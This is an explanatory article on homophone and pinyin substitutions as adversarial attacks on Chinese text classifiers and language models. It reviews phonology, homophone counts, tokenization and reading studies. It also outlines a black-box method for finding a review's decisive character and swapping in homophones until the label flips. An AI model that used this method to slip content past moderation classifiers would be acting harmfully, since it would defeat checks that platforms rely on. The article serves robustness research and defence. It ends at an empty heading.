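# Homophone and pinyin substitutions as adversarial attacks on Chinese language models

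## How Chinese writing separates sound from character, and why that matters to a model

A homophone substitution replaces a Chinese character or word with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. Many characters share a pronunciation, so a writer usually has several possible substitutes. A Chinese reader can often recover the intended word from its sound and the rest of the sentence. A language model receives only the characters, so the swap may lead it to a wrong answer about a text that a person would still understand. Replacing a character with its pinyin, or romanised spelling, can have the same effect.

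The separation of sound from character matters in practice because Chinese-language review sites, shops and social platforms use classifiers to sort more text than their staff could read. A classifier is a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative. A short hotel complaint illustrates the difficulty: 服务很差 (fúwù hěn chà, "the service is poor").

### Characters, syllables and pinyin

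A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable and carries a meaning. In the complaint, 服务 means "service", 很 means "very" and 差 means "poor". *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program for attacking Chinese classifiers, gives the typical word length as two to four characters, though 很 and 差 are single-character words here. Chinese writers leave no spaces between words, so software that works with words must first find the boundaries: 服务 | 很 | 差. Replacing a character inside a word can disrupt this step. If someone writes 服雾, with 雾 (wù, "fog") for 务 (wù), a program that looks words up in a dictionary no longer finds "service" and may be left with two unrelated characters.

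A Mandarin syllable has an initial (the opening consonant, which may be absent), a final (the rest of the sounds) and a tone (the pitch pattern). In 差, read here as chà, the initial is ch, the final is a, and the tone falls. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, count 21 initials, 39 finals and four tones, not counting the unstressed "neutral" tone. Tone distinguishes words, as consonants do. For example, chā (high level tone) can be 插 ("insert"), chá (rising tone) can be 茶 ("tea"), and chà (falling tone) can be 差.

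Pinyin is the official romanised spelling of Mandarin. Writers mark the tone with an accent (chà) or a number (cha4), or omit it when in a hurry (cha).

The character 差 doesn't spell out its pronunciation, "chà", the way the letters of a Spanish word do. Many characters contain a part that hints at the pronunciation, but often only loosely. The right-hand side of 擦 (cā, "wipe") is 察 (chá), which has the same final but a different initial and tone. The character 岔 (chà, "fork in a road") is made up of 分 (fēn) and 山 (shān), and neither hints at its pronunciation.

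Some characters are also polyphonic, meaning they have more than one pronunciation. 差 is read chà in 很差, chā in 差别 ("difference") and chāi in 出差 ("travel on business"). A program that looks up substitutes for 差 without checking the context could therefore choose 拆 (chāi, "tear down"), and a reader of 服务很拆 would have little indication that 差 was meant.

Most people who write Chinese on a keyboard type pinyin, then pick from the characters or words that the input software lists for that spelling. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the list that one popular program offers for "yi yi", which includes 意义 ("meaning"), 异议 ("objection"), 疑义 ("doubt") and more than a dozen others. Users who slip, or who are unsure which character is correct, can therefore pick a wrong word that has the right spelling. Since users seldom enter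 tones, the wrong word's tone may differ. Speakers with a regional accent may also type the wrong letters. Zhang and colleagues think that readers get used to such mistakes and so cope well with deliberate substitutions, which is plausible but would need to be tested on readers.

### One complaint, rewritten four ways

| Change to 差 (chà) | Result | What the substitute normally means | What has changed in the sound |
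|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect homophone | 服务很岔 | 岔, chà: fork, diverge | Nothing |
| Tone change | 服务很查 | 查, chá: check, look up | Tone |
| Near-homophone | 服务很擦 | 擦, cā: wipe | Initial (c for ch) and tone |
| Pinyin replacement | 服务很cha | None | The spelling omits the tone |

A perfect homophone has the same initial, final and tone as the original. A toneless homophone has the same pinyin letters, whether or not the tone matches. Both 岔 and 查 are toneless homophones of 差, but only 岔 is a perfect one. A near-homophone sounds similar but differs in tone or in a sound that speakers easily confuse. The term covers both 查 and 擦, so it helps to state exactly what differs.

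Researchers define "homophone" differently. In *Expanding Scope*, a study that adapts English attack methods to Chinese, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) draw their "homophones" from characters with the same Latin spelling. Argot also includes near-homophones, made by swapping c with ch, z with zh and s with sh at the start of a syllable, or an with ang, en with eng and in with ing at the end. Readers may therefore have faced quite different tasks in two experiments with "homophone attacks", so the results are not directly comparable.

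Unlike the other substitutions, pinyin replacement spells out the sound. But it removes the character, so "cha" on its own could stand for 差, 岔, 查 or any other character with that spelling.

### From characters to tokens and vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens and gives each an identifying number. Many older Chinese models treat every character as one token, so the complaint becomes four numbers. The tokenizers of more recent models usually give frequent strings such as 服务 a token of their own, and some break rare characters into bytes, the units in which a computer stores them. Neither the numbers nor the bytes encode pronunciation, so they don't show that 岔 sounds like 差.

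The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. Training the model to predict words in a large body of text adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. Writers use 差 in complaints and for bad marks and poor results, and 岔 for forks in roads and interrupted conversations. The two characters sound the same but share hardly any contexts, so training tends to give them different vectors.

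A very simple classifier shows what follows for the hotel complaint. Let v(c) be the vector of character c, let w be a list of weights that the classifier has learned, and let b be a constant. The score for "negative" is

s(x) = b + w·v(服) + w·v(务) + w·v(很) + w·v(差),

and the classifier answers "negative" when s is above zero. Replacing 差 with 岔 changes the score by w·v(岔) − w·v(差). Pronunciation does not enter this expression unless training has happened to put it into the vectors. Suppose that 差 contributes 3, that everything else adds up to −1, and that 岔 contributes 0 (the figures are invented). The score drops from 2 to −1 and the complaint becomes a positive review. The model need not mistake 岔 for praise. It is enough that the evidence for a complaint has gone.

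Si and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this account. They trained small models in the style of BERT, a Google model from 2018, with the same data and settings but different tokenizers, and then replaced a random share of the characters in the test texts with homophones. Models of that size and age are history now and their scores are no guide to current systems, but the comparison between tokenizers is still instructive. The task was to sort news titles into 15 topics:

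- With one token per character, accuracy fell from 64.10% on clean text to 25.20% when the substitution rate was 37.5%.
- With a tokenizer that first converted characters to pinyin, so that homophones produced identical tokens, accuracy stayed at 63.28%.
- With a tokenizer that converted characters to pinyin but added a number to keep homophones apart, accuracy fell from 63.68% to 27.53%.

The second result was guaranteed, since that model received the same input before and after the swap. The third is more interesting because the tokenizer had access to a spelling of the sound, yet this gave almost no protection once the homophones had separate codes.

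BERT and the large language models that followed it do more than sum separate vectors. They pass the vectors through many layers, and each layer adjusts a token's vector based on its neighbours. In 服务很岔, the neighbours help a good deal, because after "the service is very" a reader expects an adjective, and 岔 ("fork") is not one. But context alone can't determine which adjective was meant, because 服务很好 ("the service is good") fits just as well as 服务很差 ("the service is bad"). To choose between them, a model needs some connection between 岔 and 差, which has to come from sound or from memory.

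Language models connect characters that sound alike mostly indirectly, through pinyin. Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, a set of tests on sound for language models, suggest that this comes from the training text, where a word often appears with its pinyin but hardly ever with a newly invented homophone. A model can therefore have strong links from 岔 to "chà" and from "chà" to 差, but only a weak direct link from 岔 to 差. Models did better when Yue and colleagues asked them to convert the characters to pinyin and then the pinyin to the intended word, rather than do both in one step. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often go through pinyin without being asked. A classifier that produces a label in one pass cannot do this, though its vectors may still contain some information about pronunciation.

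A model can also interpret a substitution from memory. If thousands of people write the same substitution online, the substitute appears in enough contexts for a model to learn what it stands for without using its sound. Ji and colleagues, reviewing earlier tests, report that models relied on memorised internet substitutions and did much worse on controlled or rare ones. A high score on well-known substitutions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle 服务很岔.

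English models are also vulnerable to adversarial misspellings. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "folish" for "foolish", which keeps six of the seven letters, so a reader hardly notices the change. A tokenizer may well split "folish" into unfamiliar pieces, but some of them may overlap with those of the correct word, and a spelling checker can flag "folish" because it is not a word. In typed Chinese, the wrong character is always a real character with its own meaning. 岔, for example, is in every dictionary, and only the surrounding sentence shows that it is wrong. The nearest English parallel is "the service is pour" for "the service is poor", but to match Chinese, English would need several such homophones for most of its words, with no letters in common.

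### What makes an altered text adversarial

Suppose a classifier f assigns a text x its correct label y, so that f(x) = y. An altered text x' is an adversarial example if f(x') ≠ y but x' still means the same as x to a human reader. For example, if x is 服务很差 and y is "negative", then x' = 服务很岔 is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it "positive" and readers still understand it as a complaint about the service. An attacker may accept any wrong label or may want a particular one, s, which requires f(x') = s. These goals are equivalent when there are only two labels. The model under attack is called the target model.

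The condition f(x) = y matters because if the model already misjudged the original text, the change didn't cause the error. Liu and colleagues therefore leave such texts out of their tests.

The condition on meaning is much harder to check, because a program can compare two labels but cannot tell what readers understand. Liu and colleagues use a second model in place of readers to rate the similarity of the two sentences, and they discard any alteration that scores 0.9 or less. But the second model also works from tokens and vectors, so it may reject a homophone that any reader would recognize. A substitution can also change the meaning for readers. 意义 ("meaning") and 异议 ("objection") are perfect homophones, and a sentence can make sense with either. If a classifier changes its answer when "has meaning" becomes "has an objection", the new answer may be correct.

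Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box according to the attacker's knowledge. In a black-box attack, such as Argot, the attacker can send texts to the target model and see the label and confidence score, but does not have the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The attacker can still find the word that most affects the label of a short negative review by deleting each word in turn and noting which deletion most lowers the confidence in "negative". In the hotel complaint, that word would presumably be 差.

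A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can directly calculate how changing each token's vector would change the score. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, for example when the attacker knows which public model a company started from but not how the company adapted it. Zhang and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic because companies usually customise the public models they use.

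A model can cope well with ordinary typing errors and still be easy to attack. Typing errors fall wherever the typist slips. In the news-title experiment, random substitutions at a rate of 7.5% lowered the character-based model's score by only about one percentage point, and most of them probably missed the characters that decided the topic. An attacker looks for those characters and keeps trying substitutes until the label changes.

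Wordplay is different because the writer wants readers to notice the substitution. *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (2018) gives the example of 砖家 for 专家 ("specialist"). Both are pronounced zhuānjiā, but the first character of 砖家 means "brick", and Chinese internet users apply the word mockingly to specialists who talk nonsense. If this substitution changes a sentiment classifier's output from neutral to negative, the new output is correct, and a test would be wrong to count it as a successful attack.

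## How many Chinese characters share a pronunciation

An attacker who wants to replace 差 (chà) in a hotel complaint needs another character with the same sound, and almost every Chinese character has one. Mandarin has about 1,300 syllables if tones are counted and about 400 if they are not, while even a small dictionary has more than 9,000 characters. The number of candidates for a particular character depends on its syllable and on how many rare characters are included in the count.

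### Counting syllables and characters

According to Huff's Oxford thesis, *A Study of Mandarin Homophony* (2017), Mandarin has around 400 syllables without tone and 1,255 with it, compared with around 9,000 in English. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* gives 418 and 1,298. Counts can be expected to differ slightly because some syllables are rare or purely colloquial. Many of the 1,600 possible combinations of 400 syllables and four tones do not exist. In Huff's corpus, 59 of the 399 toneless syllables occur with only one tone.

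Counts of characters vary far more. The Chinese government's 2013 standard list has 8,105 characters, including a tier of 3,500 for everyday use. With 1,298 syllables, that averages 2.7 characters per syllable for the everyday tier and 6.2 for the whole list. The brain-signal paper puts the total at about 13,000 characters, which makes ten per syllable. Huff, who left out very rare characters, arrives at about 3.2 homophones per toned syllable.

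The syllable yì is the usual example of a pronunciation shared by many characters. The *Cihai*, a large dictionary, lists 149 characters for it. Li (2012), in *Characterizing Ranked Chinese Syllable-to-Character Mapping Spectrum*, found 83 in a much smaller dictionary and judged only about 24 of them to be in common use. Some of the others are so rare that readers may never have seen them, and readers cannot sound out a character they don't know. The number of yì characters that would work in a substitution people are meant to understand is therefore closer to 24 than 149.

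Li's dictionary has 9,212 characters, some with more than one pronunciation, for a total of 9,505 readings in 1,280 toned syllables. Only 203 of these syllables have a single character, so about 98% of the readings have at least one perfect homophone.

The share is lower for common characters. Duanmu and Dong's *Homophone Density and Word Length in Chinese* reproduces counts that Jinyun Ke published in 2006, based mostly on some 3,000 common characters. In Beijing speech, these characters use 1,125 syllables, 67% of which have more than one character. The other 33%, about 370 syllables, have one character each, so roughly 88% of the characters have a homophone with the same tone. If tone is ignored, almost every character has a homophone. A 1988 dictionary sorts 7,785 characters into 414 toneless syllables, only 22 of which have a single character.

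Native Mandarin speakers often misjudge whether a character has a homophone. In *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin*, they made this judgment about single characters. Among characters with no homophone, they wrongly said yes to 61.5% of those like the one for ròu, whose pinyin spelling also occurs with other tones, and to 46.4% of those like the one for diū, whose spelling occurs with only one tone. The error rate in a comparable English task was under 2%. An English reader can try other spellings of "neat" and find that none is a word, but the form of a Chinese character doesn't provide a similar list of candidates to check. Anyone building a set of substitutions therefore needs a pronunciation dictionary, even if the whole team speaks Mandarin.

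### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose a language has three syllables, with 1, 2 and 9 characters. The mean is 4 characters per syllable. But nine of the twelve characters belong to the largest group, so a randomly chosen character is, on average, in a group of (1 + 4 + 81)/12, or about 7.2 characters. The second figure is the relevant one because an attacker starts from a character in a text rather than a syllable.

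In general, if syllable i has nᵢ characters, the expected group size for a random character is

Σnᵢ² / Σnᵢ = m + s²/m,

where m is the mean number of characters per syllable and s is the standard deviation. For Li's dictionary m is 7.4 and s is 7.6, which gives about 15. A randomly chosen reading thus has about 14 perfect homophones, whereas the plain average suggests six. The median syllable has only five characters.

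Duanmu and Dong give a full distribution for one-syllable nouns in the *Modern Chinese Dictionary*, which allows the same calculation. Their 8,706 nouns form homophone groups with a mean size of 8.2, but a random noun is in a group of 16.5 on average. Excluding names, chemical terms and dialect or archaic words leaves 4,968 nouns and lowers the figures to 5.4 and 9.9. In both cases, the second figure is about twice the first. These figures don't measure how many substitutes are available, because Duanmu and Dong count a character with two noun meanings twice and leave out verbs and adjectives.

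All these draws are from a dictionary, so an obscure character counts as much as 很 ("very"). The figure could be higher or lower in running text.

Li found that the tenth of syllables with the most readings accounts for a third of all readings. Huff found that syllables that occur with more tones also have more characters for each tone. The syllable ji occurs with all four tones and has an average of 13.5 homophones for each, while 谬 (miù, "absurd") is the only character in Huff's corpus spelled miu in any tone. The number of homophones an attacker can choose from therefore varies widely from one character to the next. In Li's dictionary, 机 (jī, "machine") has 42 perfect homophones and 能 (néng, "can") has none.

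### Words of two characters

If m characters share the first sound of a two-character word and n share the second, there are m × n − 1 ways to rewrite the word with perfect homophones. For 意义 (yìyì, "meaning"), Li's 83 characters for yì give 83 × 83 − 1 = 6,888 altered strings, and the 24 common ones alone give 575.

Very few such strings are words. According to Duanmu and Dong, the *Modern Chinese Dictionary* has about 10,000 characters, which could form 100 million ordered pairs, but it has only 42,163 two-syllable entries, or about one for every 2,400 pairs. 异议 ("objection") is one of the strings pronounced yìyì that are words. Most rewritings are meaningless, like 服雾 for 服务 ("service").

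The same arithmetic makes homophones scarce among whole words. About 1,300 syllables can form 1.69 million two-syllable sequences, far more than the language has words to fill. Grabher (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Pinyin Uniqueness in Mandarin Chinese Lexical Items*, counted how many words have a pinyin spelling that no other word of the same length shares:

| Word length | Words counted | Share with a unique pinyin spelling |
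|---|---|---|
| One syllable | 800 most frequent | 53.1% |
| One syllable | 3,000 most frequent | 13.2% |
| Two syllables | 3,000 most frequent | 98.4% |
| Two syllables | 10,000 most frequent | 95.6% |
| Two syllables | 25,000 most frequent | 90.8% |
| Two syllables | All 57,329 | 82.6% |
| Three syllables | 6,128 | 99.2% |

Grabher published this analysis independently, without peer review, and argues that pinyin is nearly as unambiguous as characters for longer words. He leniently counts a word with two pinyin spellings as unique if either spelling is unique. But the gap between one- and two-syllable words is much too large for this rule to explain.

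Of the 57,329 two-syllable words, 17% share a pronunciation with another word, compared with about 3% if the words were spread at random over the 1.69 million sequences. This is presumably because syllables shared by many characters appear in more words. Among the 10,000 most frequent two-syllable words, the share is 4.4%. *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy* (2021) cites estimates that roughly 4% of the words in an average language are homophones, and 7.4% in English. The methods differ, so the ranking means little, but common two-syllable Chinese words do not look unusually ambiguous.

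A reader who sounds out 服雾 gets fúwù, and 服务 is the only everyday word with that sound. If an attacker replaces the one-character word 差 with 岔, the reader gets chà, which matches several words, and has to rely more on context. Changing a one-character word therefore leaves readers with less information than changing one character in a longer word.

Grabher's figures all treat syllables with different tones as different pronunciations. Pinyin.info's *Breakup of Homophones* reports a comparison of a Japanese and a Chinese dictionary in which Japanese had three times as many homophones, but a similar number when tones were ignored. This suggests that ignoring tone roughly triples the number of homophones among Chinese words. The added ambiguity applies to substitutions that ignore tone, whether they use homophones or pinyin without tone marks.

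### Characters with several pronunciations

Polyphonic characters belong to more than one group of homophones. *g2pM* (2020), which describes software that converts characters to pinyin, reports that 762 of 17,720 different characters from the Chinese Wikipedia were polyphonic. These were 4.3% of the characters but made up 18.49% of the running text. The 1988 dictionary mentioned above lists far fewer characters but has almost as many polyphonic ones, 747, or 9.6% of its total. The counts are similar because most polyphonic characters are common, so a longer list adds few.

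A program could therefore look up the wrong pronunciation for more than one character in six. The actual error rate should be well below that, because many of these characters have one reading far more common than the rest.

Even people sometimes cannot tell which pronunciation of a character is meant. A Chinese borrower who had repaid part of a loan wrote 还欠款4000元 in a note to the lender. This means "repaid a debt of 4,000 yuan" if 还 is read as huán, but "still owes 4,000 yuan" if it is read as hái. Pinyin with tone marks would have shown which was meant. The dispute ended in a lawsuit, according to a 2002 news report.

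### Sound mergers and the Lion-Eating Poet

Chinese once had many more syllables. Duanmu and Dong give over 3,000 for Middle Chinese, the language of about AD 600, counting tones. Over the following centuries sounds merged, and Mandarin lost the consonants p, t and k at the ends of syllables. The written characters stayed distinct. The first six characters of a famous poem illustrate the result:

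| | 石 | 室 | 诗 | 士 | 施 | 氏 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | stone | chamber | poetry | scholar | a surname | clan |
| Middle Chinese | dzyek | syit | syi | dzriX | sye | dzyijH |
| Cantonese | sek6 | sat1 | si1 | si6 | si1 | si6 |
| Mandarin | shí | shì | shī | shì | shī | shì |

The capital letters in the Middle Chinese row and the numbers in the Cantonese row mark tones. Six different Middle Chinese syllables have become four in Cantonese and three in Mandarin.

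The poem "Lion-Eating Poet in the Stone Den" is about a man named Shi who sets out to eat ten lions. The linguist Yuen Ren Chao published a first draft in 1916, credited to the mathematician Hu Mingfu, and later refined it. All of its 90-odd characters are spelled with the letters shi in pinyin, so a Mandarin speaker can understand it when reading it but not when hearing it. Chao used it to argue that an alphabet could not replace characters for Literary Chinese, the old written language, in which most words are one syllable long, but he did not think the same of modern Mandarin. In modern Mandarin, the opening becomes 有一位住在石室里的诗人叫施氏 ("there was a poet called Shi who lived in a stone chamber"), which is clear when spoken.

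Duanmu and Dong dispute the conclusion of many linguists that the mergers caused the longer words, with speakers adding a second syllable because too many words had come to sound alike. Many Chinese nouns have a short and a long form with the same meaning, such as 煤 and 煤炭 for "coal". If speakers created the long forms to avoid confusion, nouns with many homophones should have them more often. But in the dictionary, the correlation between the number of homophones and the share of nouns with a long form was 0.089 for all nouns and −0.126 for ordinary ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Duanmu and Dong suggest rhythm and the shortening of long words as other causes.

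Their result counts against the idea that speakers lengthened individual words only when they were likely to be confused with others. It is weaker evidence against a general drift towards longer words, which would also have lengthened nouns with few homophones.

### Regional accents and Cantonese

The counts so far are for standard Mandarin, but some readers of Chinese pronounce the characters differently. Duanmu and Dong reproduce Ke's figures for twenty varieties of Chinese. The last column below follows from the other two, assuming 3,000 characters with one reading each.

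| City | Toned syllables | Syllables with more than one character | Characters with a perfect homophone (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu (Mandarin) | 938 | 70% | 91% |
| Beijing (Mandarin) | 1,125 | 67% | 88% |
| Guangzhou (Cantonese) | 1,367 | 59% | 81% |
| Xiamen (Southern Min) | 1,855 | 54% | 72% |

A regional accent can turn a near-homophone into a perfect one. Chengdu speakers traditionally do not distinguish z, c and s from zh, ch and sh, so a substitution that changes c to ch may sound the same to them. Tones can also partly merge. *The effects of lexical frequency and homophone neighborhood density* examines an incomplete merger of the first and fourth tones among 60 speakers in the northern city of Dalian. Where that merger applies, 插 (chā, "insert") sounds similar to 差 (chà).

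Cantonese has its own polyphonic characters. *Hong Kong Chinese character psycholinguistic norms* notes that 長 ("long", 长 in simplified script) has two readings in Cantonese, coeng4 and zoeng2. The character also has two in Mandarin, cháng and zhǎng. But the groups of homophones differ between the two languages. 室 and 氏 are perfect homophones in Mandarin but are pronounced sat1 and si6 in Cantonese, so sounding out the text in Cantonese would do little to help a reader recover the original character.

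## Whether people can still read the altered text

An altered text is an adversarial example only if people still understand it. Papers on attacks usually call such texts "readable", which can mean that readers don't notice the wrong character, that they recover the intended word, or that they read at normal speed. Someone who reads 服务很岔 ("the service is very fork") may notice the error at once, hesitate, and still know that the writer meant 差 ("poor"). Psychologists have mostly measured reading speed, whereas researchers who attack classifiers have mostly asked people for ratings and labels.

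### Eye movements over a wrong character

In the standard experiment, researchers replace one character in a sentence with a homophone, a look-alike or an unrelated character, then use an eye tracker to record how long readers look at each word. If readers use sound to work out the intended character, a homophone should slow them less than an unrelated character. Chinese suits this experiment better than English, where homophones such as "blue" and "blew" usually also look similar.

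Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Reliance on orthography and phonology in reading of Chinese*, tested 36 university students and 36 nine-year-olds in Beijing. Each person read 88 sentences of 15 to 21 characters, 22 unchanged and 22 with each of three kinds of replacement for the first character of a two-character word. For example, 木偶 (mù'ǒu, "puppet") became 目偶 with the homophone 目 (mù, "eye"), 水偶 with the look-alike 水 (shuǐ, "water"), or 及偶 with the unrelated 及 (jí, "reach"). The replacement characters were about equally common and had similar numbers of strokes. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that readers spent on a word before their eyes first left it.

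| Version | Students, altered word | Students, next word | Children, altered word | Children, next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 298 | 295 | 525 | 491 |
| Look-alike | 396 | 354 | 685 | 517 |
| Homophone | 452 | 347 | 720 | 486 |
| Unrelated | 460 | 408 | 721 | 531 |

A homophone delayed the students by 154 milliseconds on the altered word, almost as much as an unrelated character did (162). The matching sound helped more on the next word, where the homophone delayed them by 52 milliseconds and the unrelated character by 113. A look-alike character caused a shorter delay than an unrelated one on both words.

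Sound helped the children earlier. They spent less time on the word before the altered one when the substitute was a homophone (538 milliseconds) than when it was an unrelated character (586 milliseconds), so they had apparently picked up the homophone's sound before looking at it directly. The students showed no such effect. The children read the word after the homophone about as fast as in the correct sentence.

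These times probably understate the disruption, because Zhou and colleagues excluded readings with backward eye movements from their analysis of the altered word. The times also don't measure how often people worked out the intended word. The students answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, but these were easy yes-or-no questions about whole sentences, and a reader could presumably answer many without working out "puppet".

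*The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences* (2023) describes a similar experiment in Tianjin. The researchers did not warn their 32 adult readers that some sentences would contain errors. In one sentence, a woman chooses a 项链 (xiàngliàn, "necklace") for her mother's birthday. The homophone version had 像链, the look-alike version had 顶链, and another version left out one stroke of 项. Homophones slowed readers more than look-alikes did, both on the first reading of the word and over the whole sentence. The missing stroke had only a marginal effect on the time for the whole sentence. Readers answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly.

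The Tianjin experiment included no unrelated characters for comparison, so it cannot show whether sound helped readers. The researchers nonetheless conclude that sound does not help at a later stage of processing when a homophone looks nothing like the right character. A homophone can be harder to get past than a look-alike and still be easier than a random character. The Beijing students' reading times show this pattern when the times for the altered word and the next word are added together.

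### How early sound matters

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether Chinese readers reach a character's meaning through its sound or directly from its written form. According to Tan and Perfetti's review of the early experiments, the controversy began when Tzeng and colleagues concluded that sound was as important in reading Chinese sentences as in reading English ones. Perfetti and others have defended the view that a character's form first activates its sound, which then leads to the meaning.

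People recognise "nurse" faster just after reading a related word such as "doctor", an effect called priming. Zhou and Marslen-Wilson (1999), in *Phonology, Orthography, and Semantic Activation in Reading Chinese*, tested whether characters that merely look or sound like the related word have the same effect. In one experiment, look-alikes that were also homophones helped no more than look-alikes that were not. In another, look-alike homophones helped as much as the related word itself when they contained a component that reliably indicates pronunciation. Zhou and Marslen-Wilson argue that visual form and sound act together and that sound has no special priority.

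Experiments with running text mostly suggest that sound affects reading at a late stage. In *Orthographic and phonological processing in reading Chinese text*, Wong and Chen (1999) changed one character in short passages. Changes in form affected how long readers first looked at the altered word, but changes in sound affected only the total reading time. Wong and Chen (2000) then showed readers only the character they were pointing at, and added a blurred view of its neighbours in a second experiment. Homophones produced the same pattern of reading times as totally dissimilar characters.

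Wong and Chen warned the readers in their 1999 study about errors, and the warning may have changed how they read. Feng, Miller, Shu and Zhang gave no warning in a 2001 experiment. Zhou and colleagues report that the 2001 experiment found that readers used sound early in English but not in Chinese, and that homophones helped later in both languages.

The Tianjin researchers object that some of Feng and colleagues' homophones also looked like the right character, so similar shape could explain the late benefit. This objection does not apply to the Beijing experiment, where raters judged the homophones no more similar in shape to the right characters than the unrelated characters (1.3 out of 5 for both), and the homophones still helped readers on the next word. The evidence that sound gives some late help is therefore fairly good.

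Sound can also help adults earlier in the reading process under favourable conditions. Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2004) studied characters that readers glimpse just before looking at them directly, and found that homophones helped. *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences* reports that most such benefits depend on conditions such as a similar visual form. The timing matters less for adversarial examples than for theories of reading, since someone reading a hotel review can usually tolerate a short delay.

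### What raters in attack studies judged

*Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the paper on the attack program Argot, describes a test of 50 texts that the program had altered. Twenty-five volunteers, all native speakers aged about 24, said whether each text was comprehensible, chose a label for it, and scored from 0 to 5 how well it kept the original meaning. The paper reports that 84% considered the texts readable, 91% gave them the original label, and the average score for meaning was 4.6.

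The volunteers saw the original next to the altered text, so they did not have to work out the original wording themselves. The program that produced the 50 texts also mixes homophones with look-alikes, synonyms, split characters and reordered characters, and the paper gives no separate ratings for each type of change. More volunteers agreed on the label than found the texts readable, which suggests that people can label a text correctly even when they find it hard to read.

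Liu and colleagues, who adapted English attacks to Chinese, had four volunteers rate 30 altered texts per method. The volunteers scored each text from 1 to 5 on fluency, meaning how coherent the sentence was, and on consistency, meaning how well the text still matched its original label, such as "negative" for a complaint.

| Kind of change | Reviews, consistency | Reviews, fluency | News, consistency | News, fluency |
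|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Look-alike | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Word suggested by a language model | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Word with a related meaning | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| All four methods combined | 3.13 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

For product reviews, raters scored homophones highest on both consistency and fluency. For news, they again rated homophones the most consistent, but found look-alike characters and words suggested by a language model more fluent. With only four raters, small differences such as 3.57 versus 3.73 mean little.

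A high consistency score doesn't show that raters worked out the original words. One review began 不好 ("not good") and complained of a pungent smell and slow delivery. The attack replaced 不 (bù, "not") with 部 (bù, "department") and 刺 (cì), the first character of "pungent", with 词 (cí, "word"). The complaint about slow delivery remained, so a rater could label the review negative from that alone.

The raters preferred homophones to look-alikes on three of the four measures, although look-alikes disrupted the Beijing students less than homophones did. The choice of look-alikes may partly explain this difference. Zhou and colleagues chose look-alikes that people rated 3.9 out of 5 for similarity, whereas Liu and colleagues picked at random among characters that share a component with the original. The raters also had time to sound out a phrase, and sound seems to help readers mainly after the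 first look.

Wang and Li (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, measured accuracy instead of opinion. Ten students read 50 original and 50 altered descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and chose between two labels for each. They were right 84% of the time on the originals and 80% on the altered texts. Since guessing alone gives 50%, these figures overstate how much the students understood. If readers know the answer with probability p and otherwise guess, their accuracy is

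a = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2a − 1,

which gives 68% for the originals and 60% for the altered texts.

The wrong label offered with an altered text was the one the classifier had chosen, while the one offered with an original text was random. The classifier's choice was probably more tempting, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with readability. More importantly, the attack chose substitutes whose vectors were close to the original character's, regardless of sound, so the result is only weak evidence about homophones. In one example, the attack replaced 宝 (bǎo) with 气 (qì).

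Wang and Li used altered texts that had already fooled the classifier, so the classifier's 0%, which they contrast with the students' 80%, was almost inevitable.

### Context, word length and the number of changes

Context can help readers repair an error, but it can also keep them from noticing it. *Monolingual and bilingual phonological activation in Cantonese* describes English experiments in which readers accepted "He ran threw the street" as meaningful more often than "He ran sew the street". Readers expect "through" from the context, and the sound of "threw" confirms it. Readers can also miss an error because they skip the word. In Tianjin, readers skipped the critical word on first reading in up to 23% of cases, whether or not it was correct.

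People who saw only the beginning of a Tianjin sentence guessed the next word correctly about 2% of the time, so readers who recovered "necklace" from 像链 would have needed its sound, its second character or the rest of the sentence. A more predictable word would presumably be easier to recover and cause a shorter delay, but neither the Beijing nor the Tianjin experiment varied predictability.

Both experiments changed only one character of a two-character word. Few common words end in 偶, so the second character of 目偶 helps readers work out the intended word. The delays and comprehension scores from these experiments may therefore understate how hard it is to read altered one-character words such as 差.

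Readers easily notice an altered word that is not in the dictionary, such as 目偶. They can miss a substitution that forms a real word, such as 异议 ("objection") for 意义 ("meaning"), and so read at normal speed but misunderstand the text.

The laboratory sentences had one wrong character in about 17 to 20. Texts in the attack studies ranged from almost untouched to heavily altered:

- Wang and Li changed an average of 2.6 characters in descriptions that averaged 94, or less than 3%.
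- Argot changed 9 to 14% of the characters in reviews to fool older classifiers, but 32 to 39% to fool BERT and similar models.
- The homophone attack by Liu and colleagues altered 38% of a review on average, and half of a news text.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not say which models their 50 rated texts had fooled. If they were the older models, the good ratings may not hold for the more heavily altered texts that fooled BERT.

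The more words an attack alters, the less likely a reader is to recover all of them. If a reader recovers each altered word with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of recovering all k words is rᵏ. With r = 0.95, an invented figure, that chance is 66% for 8 words and 21% for 30. If each word has one altered character, these correspond to roughly 10% and 38% of an 80-character review. The true chance probably falls faster, because each wrong character also removes context that would help with the others. Even so, a reader may label the review correctly from the words that remain.

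The Beijing students spent about 200 milliseconds longer in total on each homophone and the word after it, so eight homophones might add 1.6 seconds to a review that takes about 12 seconds to read. This estimate assumes that the delays simply add together and that nobody rereads.

### Accent and internet slang

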